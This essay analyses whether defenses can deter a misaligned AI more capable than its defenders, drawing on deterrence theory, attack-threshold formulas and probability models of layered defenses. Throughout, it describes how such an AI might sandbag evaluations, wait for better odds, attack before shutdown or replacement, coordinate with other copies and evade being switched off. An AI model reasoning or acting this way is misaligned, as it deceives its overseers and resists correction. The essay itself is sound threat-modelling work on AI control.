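# Can defense deter a more capable AI adversary? The feasibility of deterrence by denial

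## What deterrence by denial asks of a defender

Deterrence by denial means discouraging an attack by convincing the attacker that the attack will probably fail or gain too little. Border fortifications, vaccine stockpiles and computer networks with few flaws left to find can all have this effect. Deterrence by punishment, the better-known alternative, threatens the attacker with harm afterwards, as in the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Strategists developed both ideas for conflicts between states. AI safety researchers now apply them to misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend and might try to escape human control or take power.

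The hard case is an AI attacker that outperforms the people and systems defending against it at planning, finding weaknesses or inventing methods. It could probe many targets at once and might need only one success. Judging whether defenders could make its plans fail requires first settling how likely failure must be and over what period. That depends heavily on what the attacker wants and what it expects to happen if it doesn't attack.

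### Snyder's distinction

The American political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished denial from punishment in a short 1959 monograph. Snyder (1961), in *Deterrence and Defense*, then placed both in a broader framework that joined deterrence and defense, which strategists had tended to treat separately. Punishment, in his usage, threatens unacceptable harm in response to an unwanted act. Denial convinces the opponent that it cannot achieve its aim, or is unlikely to. Torsvoll (2017), in a review of the book, gives an example of denial: stationing conventional forces where they would make territory hard to conquer.

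Snyder also distinguished deterrence from defense. Deterrence works on the enemy's intentions, while defense reduces the enemy's ability to do damage if deterrence fails. A country can have either without the other. It may be able to repel an invasion but not to devastate the invader's homeland, or the reverse. So a society that survives a damaging attack has defended itself but failed to deter the attacker. Torsvoll explains that Snyder weighed the two together by multiplying the probability of an attack by the damage it would do, adding the cost of preparing, and looking for the forces that made the total smallest. If an attack would permanently end human control, the damage is so large that even a small change in the attack's probability outweighs almost everything else in the sum.

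Denial has some practical advantages over punishment. Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* takes a comparison of the two from Snyder's 1959 monograph. Punishment threatens great damage, but the defender may hesitate to carry it out. A denial force does less harm, but it will very likely act, and the attacker can calculate the harm more easily. *Beyond deterrence* (2023) adds that a state can demonstrate denial capabilities in exercises more easily than it can prove its will to retaliate, and that it can still use those capabilities for defense if deterrence fails. Snyder conceded that no perfectly sharp line divides denial from punishment, since an army that destroys an invading force does both.

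### An attacker with nothing to lose

Deterrence by punishment works only on an attacker with something to lose, and an AI system might not have much. It may place no value on its own survival, because copies of it run elsewhere or because other systems will carry its goal forward. Or it may value survival but expect to be destroyed whatever it does. *Risk-Averse AIs* (Forethought, 2026) describes this situation with the example of an AI that wants to make paperclips. If it starts making them openly, its operators will modify it or switch it off, so it gives up almost nothing by attempting a rebellion that might fail.

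*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) gives a numerical example of the same idea. An agent receives a fixed reward, r, in every time step it runs, and it values each step's reward at 99% of the previous step's. While humans control the agent, they may shut it down at any step. If it takes over, it loses some reward once and then runs forever. With a 1% chance of shutdown per step, staying under human control is worth about 50r to the agent, and taking over is worth 99r minus the one-time loss. The agent therefore takes over whenever that loss is below roughly 49r.

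Saklakov assumes that every attempt succeeds, which leaves no room for denial. Suppose instead that an attempt can fail, that failure is worth nothing, and that the one-time cost is negligible. If the chance of shutdown is 1% per step, the agent attacks only if it rates its chance of success above about 51%. That threshold falls to 9% if the chance of shutdown is 10% per step, and to 2% if it is 50%. Defenses therefore have to be better the more the agent expects humans to turn it off.

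Shutdown helps to deter attacks if it follows only from a failed one, because it makes failure worse. But if systems are shut down whether or not they behave well, they gain nothing from restraint.

### The attack threshold

The general version of this calculation needs four quantities, all measured by the attacker's own goals. Let B be the value of a successful attack, F the value of a failed one, Q the value of restraint (leaving things as they are) and c the cost of making the attempt. If the attacker puts its chance of success at p, it expects pB + (1 − p)F − c from attacking. It attacks when that exceeds Q, and rearranging gives

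p > (Q + c − F) / (B − F).

The right-hand side is the attack threshold, the lowest chance of success at which attacking beats holding back. Deterrence theorists have long used similar formulas. In Nakao's (2019) *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, an aggressor multiplies the benefit of winning by the chance of winning, subtracts the cost of fighting, and compares the result with the payoff from the status quo. Denial lowers the chance of winning, and punishment raises the cost. An older inequality, which Yamashita credits to Alexander George, has no term for the value of restraint. That term may matter most for an AI system, as a few worked cases show.

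| Attacker's situation | B | F | Q | c | Attack threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint is worth something | 100 | 0 | 20 | 1 | 21% |
| The agent expects shutdown anyway | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1% |
| A failed attempt goes unnoticed | 100 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 1.25% |
| Failure brings a penalty the agent minds | 100 | −50 | 20 | 1 | about 47% |
| The prize is vast | 1,000,000 | 0 | 20 | 1 | about 2 in 100,000 |

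In the 21% case, defenders deter the attacker if they hold its chance of success to 10%. The same defenses do not deter an agent that expects shutdown, because it will act on any chance above 1%. In the row where a failed attempt goes unnoticed, the attacker can carry on as before and loses only the resources it used in the attempt, so denial works far better when defenders detect failed attempts and respond to them. In the penalty row, punishment raises the threshold from 21% to 47%, but only because the agent minds the penalty. If it does not, F stays the same, and defenders have to lower the chance of success or raise the value of restraint.

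Restraint can also be worth so much that no defense is necessary. If Q + c is greater than B, the threshold rises above 100% and the agent holds back even when it is certain to win. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that misaligned AI would make a catastrophic takeover likely, and it considers the objection that an AI should not be expected to try to disempower humanity if the expected costs exceed the expected benefits. The paper grants that such objections have some merit but doubts that they are strong enough to bring the risk down to an acceptable level. A commenter on the forum essay *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* raised a similar objection, that a takeover can be possible and easy without being rational. Both objections are logically sound, but neither establishes what Q will be for an actual system, and a defender who relies on a high Q is no longer relying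 on denial.

Which row of the table applies depends on how the attacker values additional resources. An agent with resource-linear goals values a thousand galaxies a thousand times as much as one, so B is far larger than anything humans could offer for restraint. Forethought calculates that if such an agent thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, humans would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it peaceful. An agent with bounded goals can get most of what it wants with modest resources. In Forethought's example, the agent's utility is 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is its wealth in dollars, so about $394 gives it some 98% of the utility of unlimited wealth. If this agent thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will honor an offer of that size, it prefers the offer to a 50% chance of universal domination. Defenders then need to keep its chance of success at or below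 roughly 50%. To deter the linear agent with a small offer, they would need to keep that chance close to zero.

Forethought acknowledges that its remedy, training AI systems to be risk-averse and then paying them, stops working once a system is nearly certain it would win. The remedy also depends on the training working in a system whose other goals came out wrong, which nobody can yet count on. Still, it is a useful reminder that defenders can raise the threshold, meaning the chance of winning at which a system would attack, as well as strengthen the defenses.

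*Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, discusses the problem of large prizes in deterrence between states. It examines a proposal for the United States and China to deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. MIRI argues that denial may be too weak for this unless it makes failure almost certain, because the prize might be lasting global dominance and sabotage would probably cause only delay. MIRI allows that a cautious government might still hold back even where the expected value favored going ahead. Governments are often cautious in this way, and an AI system might be too if it were successfully trained to be.

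Denial is also harder when the defender is the weaker side. In Nakao's worked example, the defender's chance of winning is D³ / (D³ + A³), where D and A are the strengths of defender and aggressor. Evenly matched sides each win half the time. A defender with half the aggressor's strength wins one time in nine, and one with a quarter of it wins about one time in 65. Early spending on denial therefore barely improves a weak defender's chances, and Nakao concludes that a badly outmatched state should put all its resources into punishment. In the example, the defender should switch to denial only when it has about three quarters of the aggressor's strength. That advice doesn't help against an attacker that punishment cannot deter. But the formula assumes the stronger side has the advantage that a stronger army has in battle. This need not hold for software or disease control, where a cheap safeguard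 may stop an attacker of almost any strength.

### The attacker's estimate

The p in the formula is the attacker's own estimate. *Deterrence Theory for the Coming Decade* describes deterrence as psychological because it depends on what the presumed enemy believes about its prospects. An attacker that overrates itself will attack a defense it cannot beat. States have sometimes gained from bluffing because an attacker that underrates itself will leave a weak defense alone.

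A more capable attacker probably judges its chances better, so it should launch fewer hopeless attacks. But defenders also lose whatever they might have gained by bluffing, so their defenses have to be as strong as they look. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* makes the same assumption in its main case, in which an AI attempts a takeover because it judges, with reasonable accuracy, that it has a realistic chance of success. Uncertainty can still help the defender. Forethought points out that an AI in training may suspect that an apparent opportunity is a test, or that monitors are watching, and such suspicions lower its estimate of success even if the defenses are no stronger. It is hard to know how long these suspicions would last in a system that is good at telling tests from real opportunities.

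Defenders also have to estimate the attacker's chance of success, and a capable attacker can distort that estimate. It can deliberately do badly when its developers test it (sandbagging), so that they believe its chance of success is below the threshold when it is above. Advertising the defenses is risky too, because evidence detailed enough to convince an expert attacker may also help it find weaknesses.

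A capable attacker can also wait. Saklakov treats the choice as between attacking now and never attacking, which is reasonable if nothing changes, but an AI system may expect its chances to improve. In the 21% case again, suppose the agent has a 30% chance of success today. Attacking now is worth 29 to it (30% of 100, minus the cost of 1). If it expects a 60% chance of success next year and a 90% chance of still being in operation then, waiting is worth about 53, so it waits. To observers, that year of good behavior looks like successful deterrence. If its chance of lasting the year falls to 40%, waiting is worth only about 24, so it attacks at once. Planning to replace a system soon in order to prevent an attack can therefore provoke one.

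Defenders also don't know B, Q or F. *When Is Deterrence Necessary?* (Schaub 2009) criticizes Cold War planners for presuming the adversary's motives and inferring its intentions from its capabilities and worst-case scenarios. An AI system's motives may be even harder to discern, and it may not decide by expected value alone. *A very simple model of AI dealmaking* assumes that AI systems inherit human tendencies from their training data and learn rules such as honesty, which make them less likely to choose some options even when the expected value is the same. If so, attacks become gradually more likely around the threshold instead of starting exactly at it. The formula is then less exact but still as useful to defenders, because a system with such scruples is generally easier to deter than the pure expected-value maximizer the formula describes.

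### Kinds of superiority and standards of failure

An AI attacker can be "more capable" in at least three ways, and each requires a different defense. It may simply be faster and more numerous, with thousands of copies working around the clock at tasks a skilled human could do. Defenders can respond by automating their own work and limiting how often anyone can attempt access. It may be better at search, finding combinations of small flaws that human teams would miss however long they looked. Defenders then need search tools of similar quality and enough time to repair the flaws they find before the attacker uses them. Or it may discover new science and attack by a method whose principle no defender knows. A list of known threats is little help against such an attack, so defenders have to rely on broad measures such as isolation, spare capacity and the ability to recover. Because these defenses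 differ, success against a fast attacker is weak evidence that a defender could stop an inventive one.

A system's attack surface is every point where it can be attacked. For a whole society, that includes software, laboratories, power grids and the people who run them. Defense in depth means using several protective layers so that an attacker has to defeat all or most of them. It is vulnerable to common-cause failure, in which a single flaw or method defeats several layers at once. The offense-defense balance is how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of an attacker's spending. If each dollar of attack takes ten dollars to offset, even a much richer defender can run out of money.

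"Reliably fail" is just as ambiguous. It can refer to one attempt on one target at one moment, which is what most security tests measure. It can also refer to a campaign, in which the attacker tries many routes and learns from each failure, so a small chance of success per attempt may add up to a large one. An attacker deciding whether to begin will compare the threshold with its chance of success over the whole campaign, which can be far higher than tests of single attempts suggest. Or it can refer to a century, during which defenders face successive generations of AI systems, each perhaps more capable than the last. A defense with a 1% chance of failing in any given year has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in a hundred years.

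## Arguments over whether a smarter attacker will always find a way

Many researchers doubt that any defense would last even a year against an attacker smarter than the defenders. Nobody has yet faced such an attacker, so these researchers argue from games, head counts and the condition of today's infrastructure. Optimists reply that some barriers hold no matter how intelligent the attacker is, and that defenders will have advanced AI too.

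### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of MIRI, make the most general version of the pessimistic case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they think it is easy to predict that the people who build superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they argue that people can foresee that a superintelligence would win even if they can't foresee what it would do. They give the example of the chess program Stockfish 17. A human opponent can easily predict that it will win but can't predict its moves, because that would take someone at least as good at chess.

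Both players in a chess game know the rules completely, but neither can work out all the consequences, and the stronger player knows more of them. A surprising move from Stockfish is therefore evidence that the human has missed something. Similarly, a defender may have a system's full source code and still not know everything an attacker could make it do. In the comments on Kokotajlo (2025), *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, the researcher Abram Demski says he thinks that listing possible attacks and explaining how to stop each one proves little, because a superintelligence would probably choose a better attack than any on the list.

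The chess example is a good answer to people who feel safe because they cannot imagine the attack, but it is weaker evidence that the stronger player wins from any position. Chess gives both sides the same pieces, and *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* points out that the chess program AlphaZero was superhuman only in symmetric games of this kind. A program with only its king cannot checkmate anyone, however well it plays. In a real conflict, defenders choose much of the starting position, so they need to know how large an advantage they can give themselves and how large a gap in ability it would offset.

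### Strength in numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky (2022) argues that AI could win without being smarter than people. He imagines a system that can do any work a person could do remotely from a computer. Using estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that its developer could run several hundred million copies for about a year with the computing power used to train it. That is over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, and could look for ways to run more copies on each machine.

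In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes millions of copies of an AI, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. One million of them would do the work of 10 to 100 million people if their tasks divide up well. He adds that the copies may have to wait for the physical world or other software to respond.

Karnofsky doubts that people could stop the AI copies by switching off the servers. He thinks the copies could find hardware that is safe from shutdown, for instance by recruiting human allies to rent it or by faking the signs of normal work on a company's own machines. He also doubts that warning signs would help much, since the copies could act like rebels in a civil war, who often avoid doomed attacks and then fight suddenly when they see a chance to win together.

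A third objection is that if many companies and governments have AI, their systems might check each other. Karnofsky replies that this fails if the systems have goals unlike ours and are willing to coordinate against us. He assumes this coordination from the start, and it is the most important premise in his argument. Without it, the number of AIs is little guide to who would win, because a hundred million copies that report suspicious behavior would help the defense as much as the same number of attackers would help the offense.

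### One lost domain

Pessimists also argue that defenders must win everywhere. If victory in any one domain, such as hacking, biology or persuasion, would be enough for a takeover, the attacker can focus on the most weakly defended domain, and good defenses elsewhere don't help. The conclusion follows directly from the premise, but whether there is any domain where victory would be enough is a question of fact.

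An AI might escape from its developer's computers, persuade someone to copy it onto a system connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fire the weapon once and threaten to fire it again. Even this short route to power has several steps, and defenders can try to block each one. So layers of defense remain useful within a domain, even if losing a single domain would be fatal. Law-abiding defenders are also handicapped because they may not break into other people's computers to stop an attack, while the attacker can use any computer it manages to hack. But they can openly draw on money, staff and the police.

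*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that attackers have a strong advantage in two domains, biology and critical infrastructure. A new pathogen copies itself, while researchers need a long time to develop a cure, and many familiar viruses still have none. Infrastructure operators often leave known software flaws unrepaired for years because they can't interrupt a running plant, depend on old software for compatibility, or bought their software from a company that no longer exists. An attacker needs only one flaw that operators have overlooked. Hacked thermostats that switched on and off every few minutes could cause power surges that burn out transformers, which can take years to replace.

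Hendrycks and his co-authors wrote mainly about terrorists with AI assistance, and they conclude that governments should restrict access to dangerous systems. Their argument applies with more force to a superhuman attacker, but it is still about how people run infrastructure now. They note that frequent updates make the Chrome browser more resilient, so a water plant or power grid is weak partly because of how it is maintained. Their biological argument is similarly limited to cures, but clean air in a building can prevent infections that no doctor could treat.

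### Limits that intelligence does not remove

Some obstacles depend on mathematics or physics. A widely used form of encryption has 256-bit keys, of which there are about 10⁷⁷. A machine that tried a billion billion keys every second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try them all, so even a very clever attacker could not make guessing practical. But it could look for a shortcut in the cipher itself, since mathematicians have not proved that none exists. It could also steal the key or infect the computer on which someone reads the message, which is how attackers usually get around encryption today.

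An attacker on the internet cannot send commands to an isolated machine, one with no network connection. But people carry data to and from such machines, and the Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, probably reached its targets on removable drives.

Experiments also take time, and even an attacker that thinks a hundred times faster than a biologist must wait for cells to grow. Better theory and simulation would reduce the number of experiments it needs, though nobody knows by how much. The delay matters most to an attacker in a hurry, such as one that expects its developers to replace it, while a patient attacker can disguise its experiments as ordinary research.

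Defenders can also restrict a system's inputs so tightly that they can check every one. Suppose that a temperature sensor sends a control room one number from 0 to 255 over a one-way link, and that the receiving program keeps no record of earlier numbers. An engineer can test the program's response to all 256 possible messages without having to predict how an attacker might use them. An attacker that controls the sensor can still send false readings, so the engineer must also make sure that none of them leads to disaster. Few systems are this simple. An email inbox accepts almost anything, and an attacker can also exploit its owner.

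### Buterin's case for defense

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has made the fullest case for optimism. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) calls for faster work on technologies that favor defenders without giving central authorities more power. *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) applies this idea to a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In the scenario's worse ending, an AI called Consensus-1 secretly spreads biological weapons through major cities in 2030, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors.

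Buterin objects that the scenario gives one AI almost godlike powers but leaves everyone else's defenses about where they are today, even though a world that can cover fields with robot-built factories could also put filters and sensors in its buildings. He estimates that cleaner air could cut the transmission of airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate testing and quarantine by 3, and a stronger immune response by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. Measles is among the most contagious diseases known, and one person with it infects 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune. The three measures would reduce that to one or fewer, and outbreaks would die out.

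These are rough guesses, and multiplying them assumes that the measures work independently and that nearly everyone adopts them. An attacker could also design something more contagious than measles, or release it in many places at once. Buterin acknowledges that his biological argument doesn't cover mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might not recognize) or mosquito-sized killer drones. He expects a war fought with biological weapons to be extremely dangerous whatever people do.

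He claims only that an attack would probably fail in part, and that this would deter an AI that already holds a powerful position. Such an AI gains a lot from restraint, so it would attack only if it thought success was very likely. The argument is much weaker for an AI that expects to be shut down anyway.

In cybersecurity, Buterin expects defenders to win eventually. If only the attacker has a superhuman bug finder, the attacker will find many flaws. Once developers have one too, they can run it on every program and remove the flaws before release. He cites a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, but it comes from an AI-written survey and is weak evidence. His better argument is that the trusted part of a critical system can be small. He expects flaws to persist in software that nobody needs to secure and where people's intentions are hard to specify, but he thinks neither exception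 applies to who controls the machines that keep people alive.

Buterin names three conditions for defense to work. Local authorities that the hostile AI does not control must run physical security. The AI must be unable to disable everyone's defenses at once by hacking. And it must not dominate public debate so thoroughly that people see no reason to defend themselves. To meet the third condition, he proposes that people use their own AI advisers, slightly weaker than the hostile AI but loyal to the user. He concedes that the most compelling objection to his program is the shortage of time. If superintelligence is only a few years away, building defenses may not be enough, and he also supports slowing AI development.

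### Attacks that nobody can rehearse

Nuclear strategy suggests that an attacker might also hold back because it can't fully test its plan. In a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussed whether AI could enable a state to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one strike. The attacker would have to find every submarine and mobile launcher at the same moment, and one missed submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. The attacker could run simulations but couldn't test the strike on the real target, so its leaders would have to stake their country on a system that had never carried out such a strike.

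Defenders can cheaply add to the attacker's doubt by covering roads with netting, building dummy launchers or playing recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers. None of these requires technology as good as the attacker's. Seawater also blocks radar almost completely, no matter how capable the attacker's AI is.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, agrees that even an early superintelligence would have trouble preventing nuclear retaliation. States can keep their nuclear command systems off all networks, and an exotic attack, such as tiny drones that jam the launch mechanisms, would probably leave dozens of weapons ready to fire. Winter-Levy and Lalwani are less confident that command systems are safe, and consider a cyberattack on them perhaps the most plausible way to prevent retaliation. The two views are compatible, since a state may be able to isolate its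 command system but not have done so.

This partly carries over to an AI attacking humanity. A takeover that depends on hackers, pathogens and deceived officials all succeeding together would also be impossible to rehearse as a whole. But the attacker could practice many of the parts. For example, it can install a copy of the target's software on its own machine and try an exploit until it works every time. Doubt also deters a state because the surviving warheads would destroy its cities, whereas an AI willing to act on any chance of success above 1% doesn't need to be confident that its attack will work.

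Defenders also can't test a society's protections against an attacker that doesn't exist yet. Winter-Levy adds that the outcome depends on whether AI advances faster than states adapt. Rivals would notice if a state filled the ocean with sensors, but they might not notice if it got much better at analyzing data it already had.

### Does the defender need the attacker's abilities?

If defenders need AI as capable as the attacker's, they have to build the kind of system they fear and hope that it is on their side. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, a short forum post, argues that an AI able to protect people indefinitely, without itself damaging humanity's future, needs roughly every kind of capability its opponent has. The defending AI may need these capabilities at a higher or lower level than its opponent, and may also need others.

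The post gives two examples of defenders needing the same skills as attackers. Police who fight armed terrorists must be able to shoot and to track suspects. Hackers who change sides make good security staff because both jobs require knowing how computers fail. More generally, both sides have to understand the system they are fighting over and search it for weak points. If this is right, weak AI cannot protect people from strong AI.

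The post also describes how the thesis could fail. An attacker has to find only one weakness, while a defender has to show that there are none. But one general measure can sometimes rule out a whole class of attacks without anyone understanding them individually, so the defender's task may be easier than it sounds. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, does this for some kinds of software flaw.

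Several of the defenses above work this way. Someone who encrypts a file doesn't need to know how to break encryption. An air filter removes particles carrying a virus even if its maker has never heard of the virus, and a soldier can set up a decoy without understanding the satellite it's meant to fool. In each case the attack must pass through something the defender controls, and the defender can restrict everything that passes.

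The claim that a smarter attacker will always find a way is stronger where defenders must let most things through and pick out the harmful ones. A company can't refuse all email or all new software, and to spot a deceptive message or a hidden flaw, it needs judgment close to the attacker's. So does an investigator who has to work out what an intruder did and what it will do next. Weaker defenders therefore have their best chance where they can tolerate tight restrictions, which often means giving up speed, convenience or openness.

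### Denial as a policy

Even an effective defense may not deter an attacker, because the attacker knows things the defender doesn't, including its own plans and the full range of weapons it could build. States can show resolve by spending heavily on defense, but the defense may still not work. BioWatch, an American network of air samplers meant to detect biological attacks, ran for decades and did little for biodefense because its technology was poor. A capable attacker would judge such a program by its performance rather than its budget.

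The attacker can also switch weapons. An essay in the newsletter The Course Correct argues that no single offense-defense balance exists, because the balance depends on who is attacking whom, with what and for what purpose. In its hypothetical example, a country spends billions on border walls to stop an invasion. Its neighbor has contagious biological weapons but has never dared to use them, since the disease would spread back across the border. The walls remove that danger, so the neighbor can now attack. The essay warns against relying mainly on defensive technology and calls for more attention to alliances, investigation and the ability to neutralize threats.

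Blocking a weapon can still help, because a rational attacker will already have chosen its best route and must now use a worse one. Suppose an attacker needs at least a 21% chance of success before it will attack, and has one route with a 40% chance and another with 30%. If defenders close the better route, it will attack by the other. If the other route offers only 10%, closing the better one deters it. Defenders therefore gain most when they strengthen several domains together, and may gain nothing from perfecting one.

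Kokotajlo raises the more basic problem of where the defenses would come from. In his scenario, the most advanced systems are all misaligned and working together, and people rely on them for research. He grants that a well-aligned rival could prepare countermeasures to any particular attack, but he expects the leading systems to prevent such a rival from appearing, or to quietly neglect the defenses that threatened their plans. He also thinks a six-month lead over an aligned rival would probably be decisive.

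Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, disagrees on both points in the comments. He argues that building physical infrastructure takes years, so a defender six months behind should have time to respond. He also suggests that developers could ask their AI for the 50 most promising defenses and have human experts draw up a separate list. A good idea missing from the AI's list would be grounds for suspicion. Kokotajlo doubts that a company would agree on what the omission meant, since experts often disagree about priorities for innocent reasons. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky argues that societies seldom build defenses in advance, even when they could. He asks why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions encouraged by chatbots before such cases appeared.

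Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than hunt the wolves. Kokotajlo agrees where armor is practical, but notes that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because they can't make everyone impossible to kill. For superintelligence, he prefers to make sure the most powerful systems are aligned. He concedes that a real conflict would probably be messier than the quick victory in his scenario, and that defenders would do better if AI developed more slowly.

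### What would settle the dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to a few factual premises, and evidence could bear on each of them.

- Careful developers can use up the serious flaws in a critical program. If they can, each new generation of search tools should find fewer such flaws in the same well-maintained code. If every generation finds as many as the last, the pessimists are right about software.
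- A sufficient handicap cancels a large gap in ability. Contests between unequal players can measure how much material, time or information the weaker side needs, and whether the amount keeps growing as the stronger side improves.
- At least one domain is both sufficient for a takeover and impossible to protect. For disease, researchers can measure how much filtration and rapid testing reduce transmission in real buildings, and whether the reductions multiply as Buterin assumes.
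- Defenders will have trustworthy AI not far behind the best. The relevant figures are the gap in months between leading developers, the time defenders take to put a new capability to use, and the share of deliberately planted sabotage that their checks detect.
- AI systems will side with each other against people. Developers can give AI monitors the opportunity to report misbehaving copies or cover for them, although a capable system might recognize the test.
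- Success in rehearsal carries over to the real target. If attacks that work on copies often fail against live systems, attackers have good reason to doubt their chances. If they nearly always work, the argument from nuclear forces has little application to software.

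## Models of many attack routes and layered defenses

A common saying in security is that the attacker needs to succeed only once, while the defender has to succeed every time. How true this is depends on how many attempts the attacker gets, how many defenses each attempt has to get past, and what happens when an attempt fails. Simple probability calculations show how much each factor matters, but the results depend heavily on which events influence each other.

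Some security specialists object to using probability here because attackers act deliberately, not at random. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, reply that the attacker is unsure about the system and its owner is unsure about the attacker, so both have to reason in probabilities. For one-off events, such as an attack by a hostile government, these probabilities are degrees of belief, not frequencies. They don't expect the models to give precise forecasts, but value them for showing which quantities matter most, which is often clear even when the numbers are rough.

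### Repeated attempts

Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, so that it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances of the others, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is 1%, the attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding in ten attempts, 63% in 100, and more than 99% in 500. The saying is right in the long run, since any p above zero makes success nearly certain if N is large enough. In a finite campaign, though, defenders can keep the attacker's overall chance of success below an attack threshold of 21%. To do so, they must hold p below about 0.24% for 100 attempts, or about 0.0024% for 10,000.

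Defenders can also reduce N. A thief who may guess a random four-digit PIN as often as he likes will get it within 10,000 tries. If the bank blocks the card after three wrong guesses, his chance is 0.03%.

In practice, attempts are rarely independent. Littlewood and Strigini note that a program that fails on a particular input will fail again whenever the same conditions recur. Similarly, an exploit that doesn't work against a machine will usually keep failing until the machine changes, so trying it a thousand times is little better than trying it once. Deceptive emails to a thousand different employees are closer to independent attempts, although the employees may share an email filter and the same security training.

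Attempts are also not independent if nobody knows whether there is a flaw to find. Suppose a program has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw, and each search of a flawed program has a 10% chance of finding it. A single search then succeeds 1% of the time, as before. But 100 searches have only a 10% chance of success, instead of the 63% they would have if they were independent, because nine times out of ten there is nothing to find. It therefore matters a great deal whether developers can find and fix all the serious flaws in a program. If they can, further attempts gain the attacker almost nothing.

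Learning has the opposite effect. If an attacker's chance of success starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point after each failure, it has a 43% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, compared with 10% for an attacker that learns nothing. A more capable attacker would presumably learn more from each failure. It could also gain more from its first success, since intruders who find a hole may exploit it intensively until the owner closes it.

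### Layers and shared weaknesses

Each independent layer of defense multiplies an attack's chance of success by the fraction of attacks that layer lets through. If five independent layers each stop 90% of attacks, 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, get through all of them. A hundred independent attempts then have only a 0.1% chance of succeeding even once. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) criticizes the fact that everyone recommends layers but nobody says how much a layer helps. In this calculation, each layer reduces the number of successful attacks by a factor of ten.

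The calculation assumes that the attacker must beat all five layers in a single attempt and start again if any layer stops it. If it can instead keep its position behind each layer it beats while it works on the next, it needs about ten tries per layer, or 50 in total instead of 100,000. Layers therefore give far more protection if defenders detect and remove intruders between them.

The other assumption is that the layers fail independently. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of using a method that defeats all five layers at once, such as a stolen administrator password that works everywhere. About 1% of attempts would then succeed, a thousand times as many as before, and 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Adding a sixth layer open to the same method would make almost no difference, but halving the chance of such a method would nearly halve the share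 of attempts that succeed.

The 63% applies to an attacker with 100 different methods, each with an independent 1% chance of working against every layer. If the 1% is instead the probability that the layers share a single flaw that any attempt would expose, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is only about 1.1%. An inventive attacker is probably closer to the first case, because it keeps producing methods that the defenders have not considered.

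A capable attacker has good reason to look for common-cause failures, because beating five layers separately takes five pieces of work, any of which may fail or attract attention. Littlewood and Strigini use the example of the internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers find addresses and can stand in for one another. Fires and floods at the different sites are nearly independent, so they are very unlikely to disable all 13. Attacking every building, or guessing a separate strong password for every server, takes about 13 times the effort of attacking one. But if all the servers run software with the same defect, an attacker who finds it can enter all of them with little extra work.

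Extra servers can even make a system less secure if an attacker can corrupt one and use it to mislead the others, because each added server is another place to start. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini raise the same concern about control systems, where duplicating the communication channels to the controlled equipment may enlarge the attack surface and increase the overall risk.

Engineers can also design several layers around the same mistaken idea of what might go wrong. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes a 2008 accident at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. An electrical fault released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel, and the gas flowed out much faster than in the worst credible incident described in an earlier risk analysis. An attacker that discovers new science could deliberately look for events missing from such an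 analysis, and all the layers based on it might fail together.

### What diversity can do

Defenders can reduce this danger by making layers differ. Littlewood and Strigini consider two programs, A and B, that watch a network for intruders. If A misses a share Q_A of attacks and B misses a share Q_B, the chance that both miss the next attack is

Q_A × Q_B + covariance.

The covariance measures how strongly the two programs tend to miss the same attacks. It is positive if they do, negative if each tends to catch what the other misses, and zero if their weaknesses are unrelated. In some experiments with diverse software, the covariance was much larger than the product.

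The table compares three invented pairs of detectors. Every detector misses 10% of attacks on average, so they would all look equally good if tested individually.

| Weaknesses of the pair | What each detector misses | Both miss an average attack | Both miss the attacker's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 10% of every type | 1% | 1% |
| Shared | 2% of familiar attacks and 82% of novel ones (a tenth of all attacks are novel) | 6.8% | 67% |
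| Opposite | A misses 19% of type 1 and 1% of type 2, and B the reverse (both types are equally common) | 0.19% | 0.19% |

The last column matters most against a capable attacker, because such an attacker chooses which attacks to send. Against the pair with a shared weakness, it would send only novel attacks, and two-thirds of them would get through. Defenders could not foresee this from averages of past attacks. Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommend measuring detectors separately for each type of attack, although defenders can't do this for a type that nobody has thought of.

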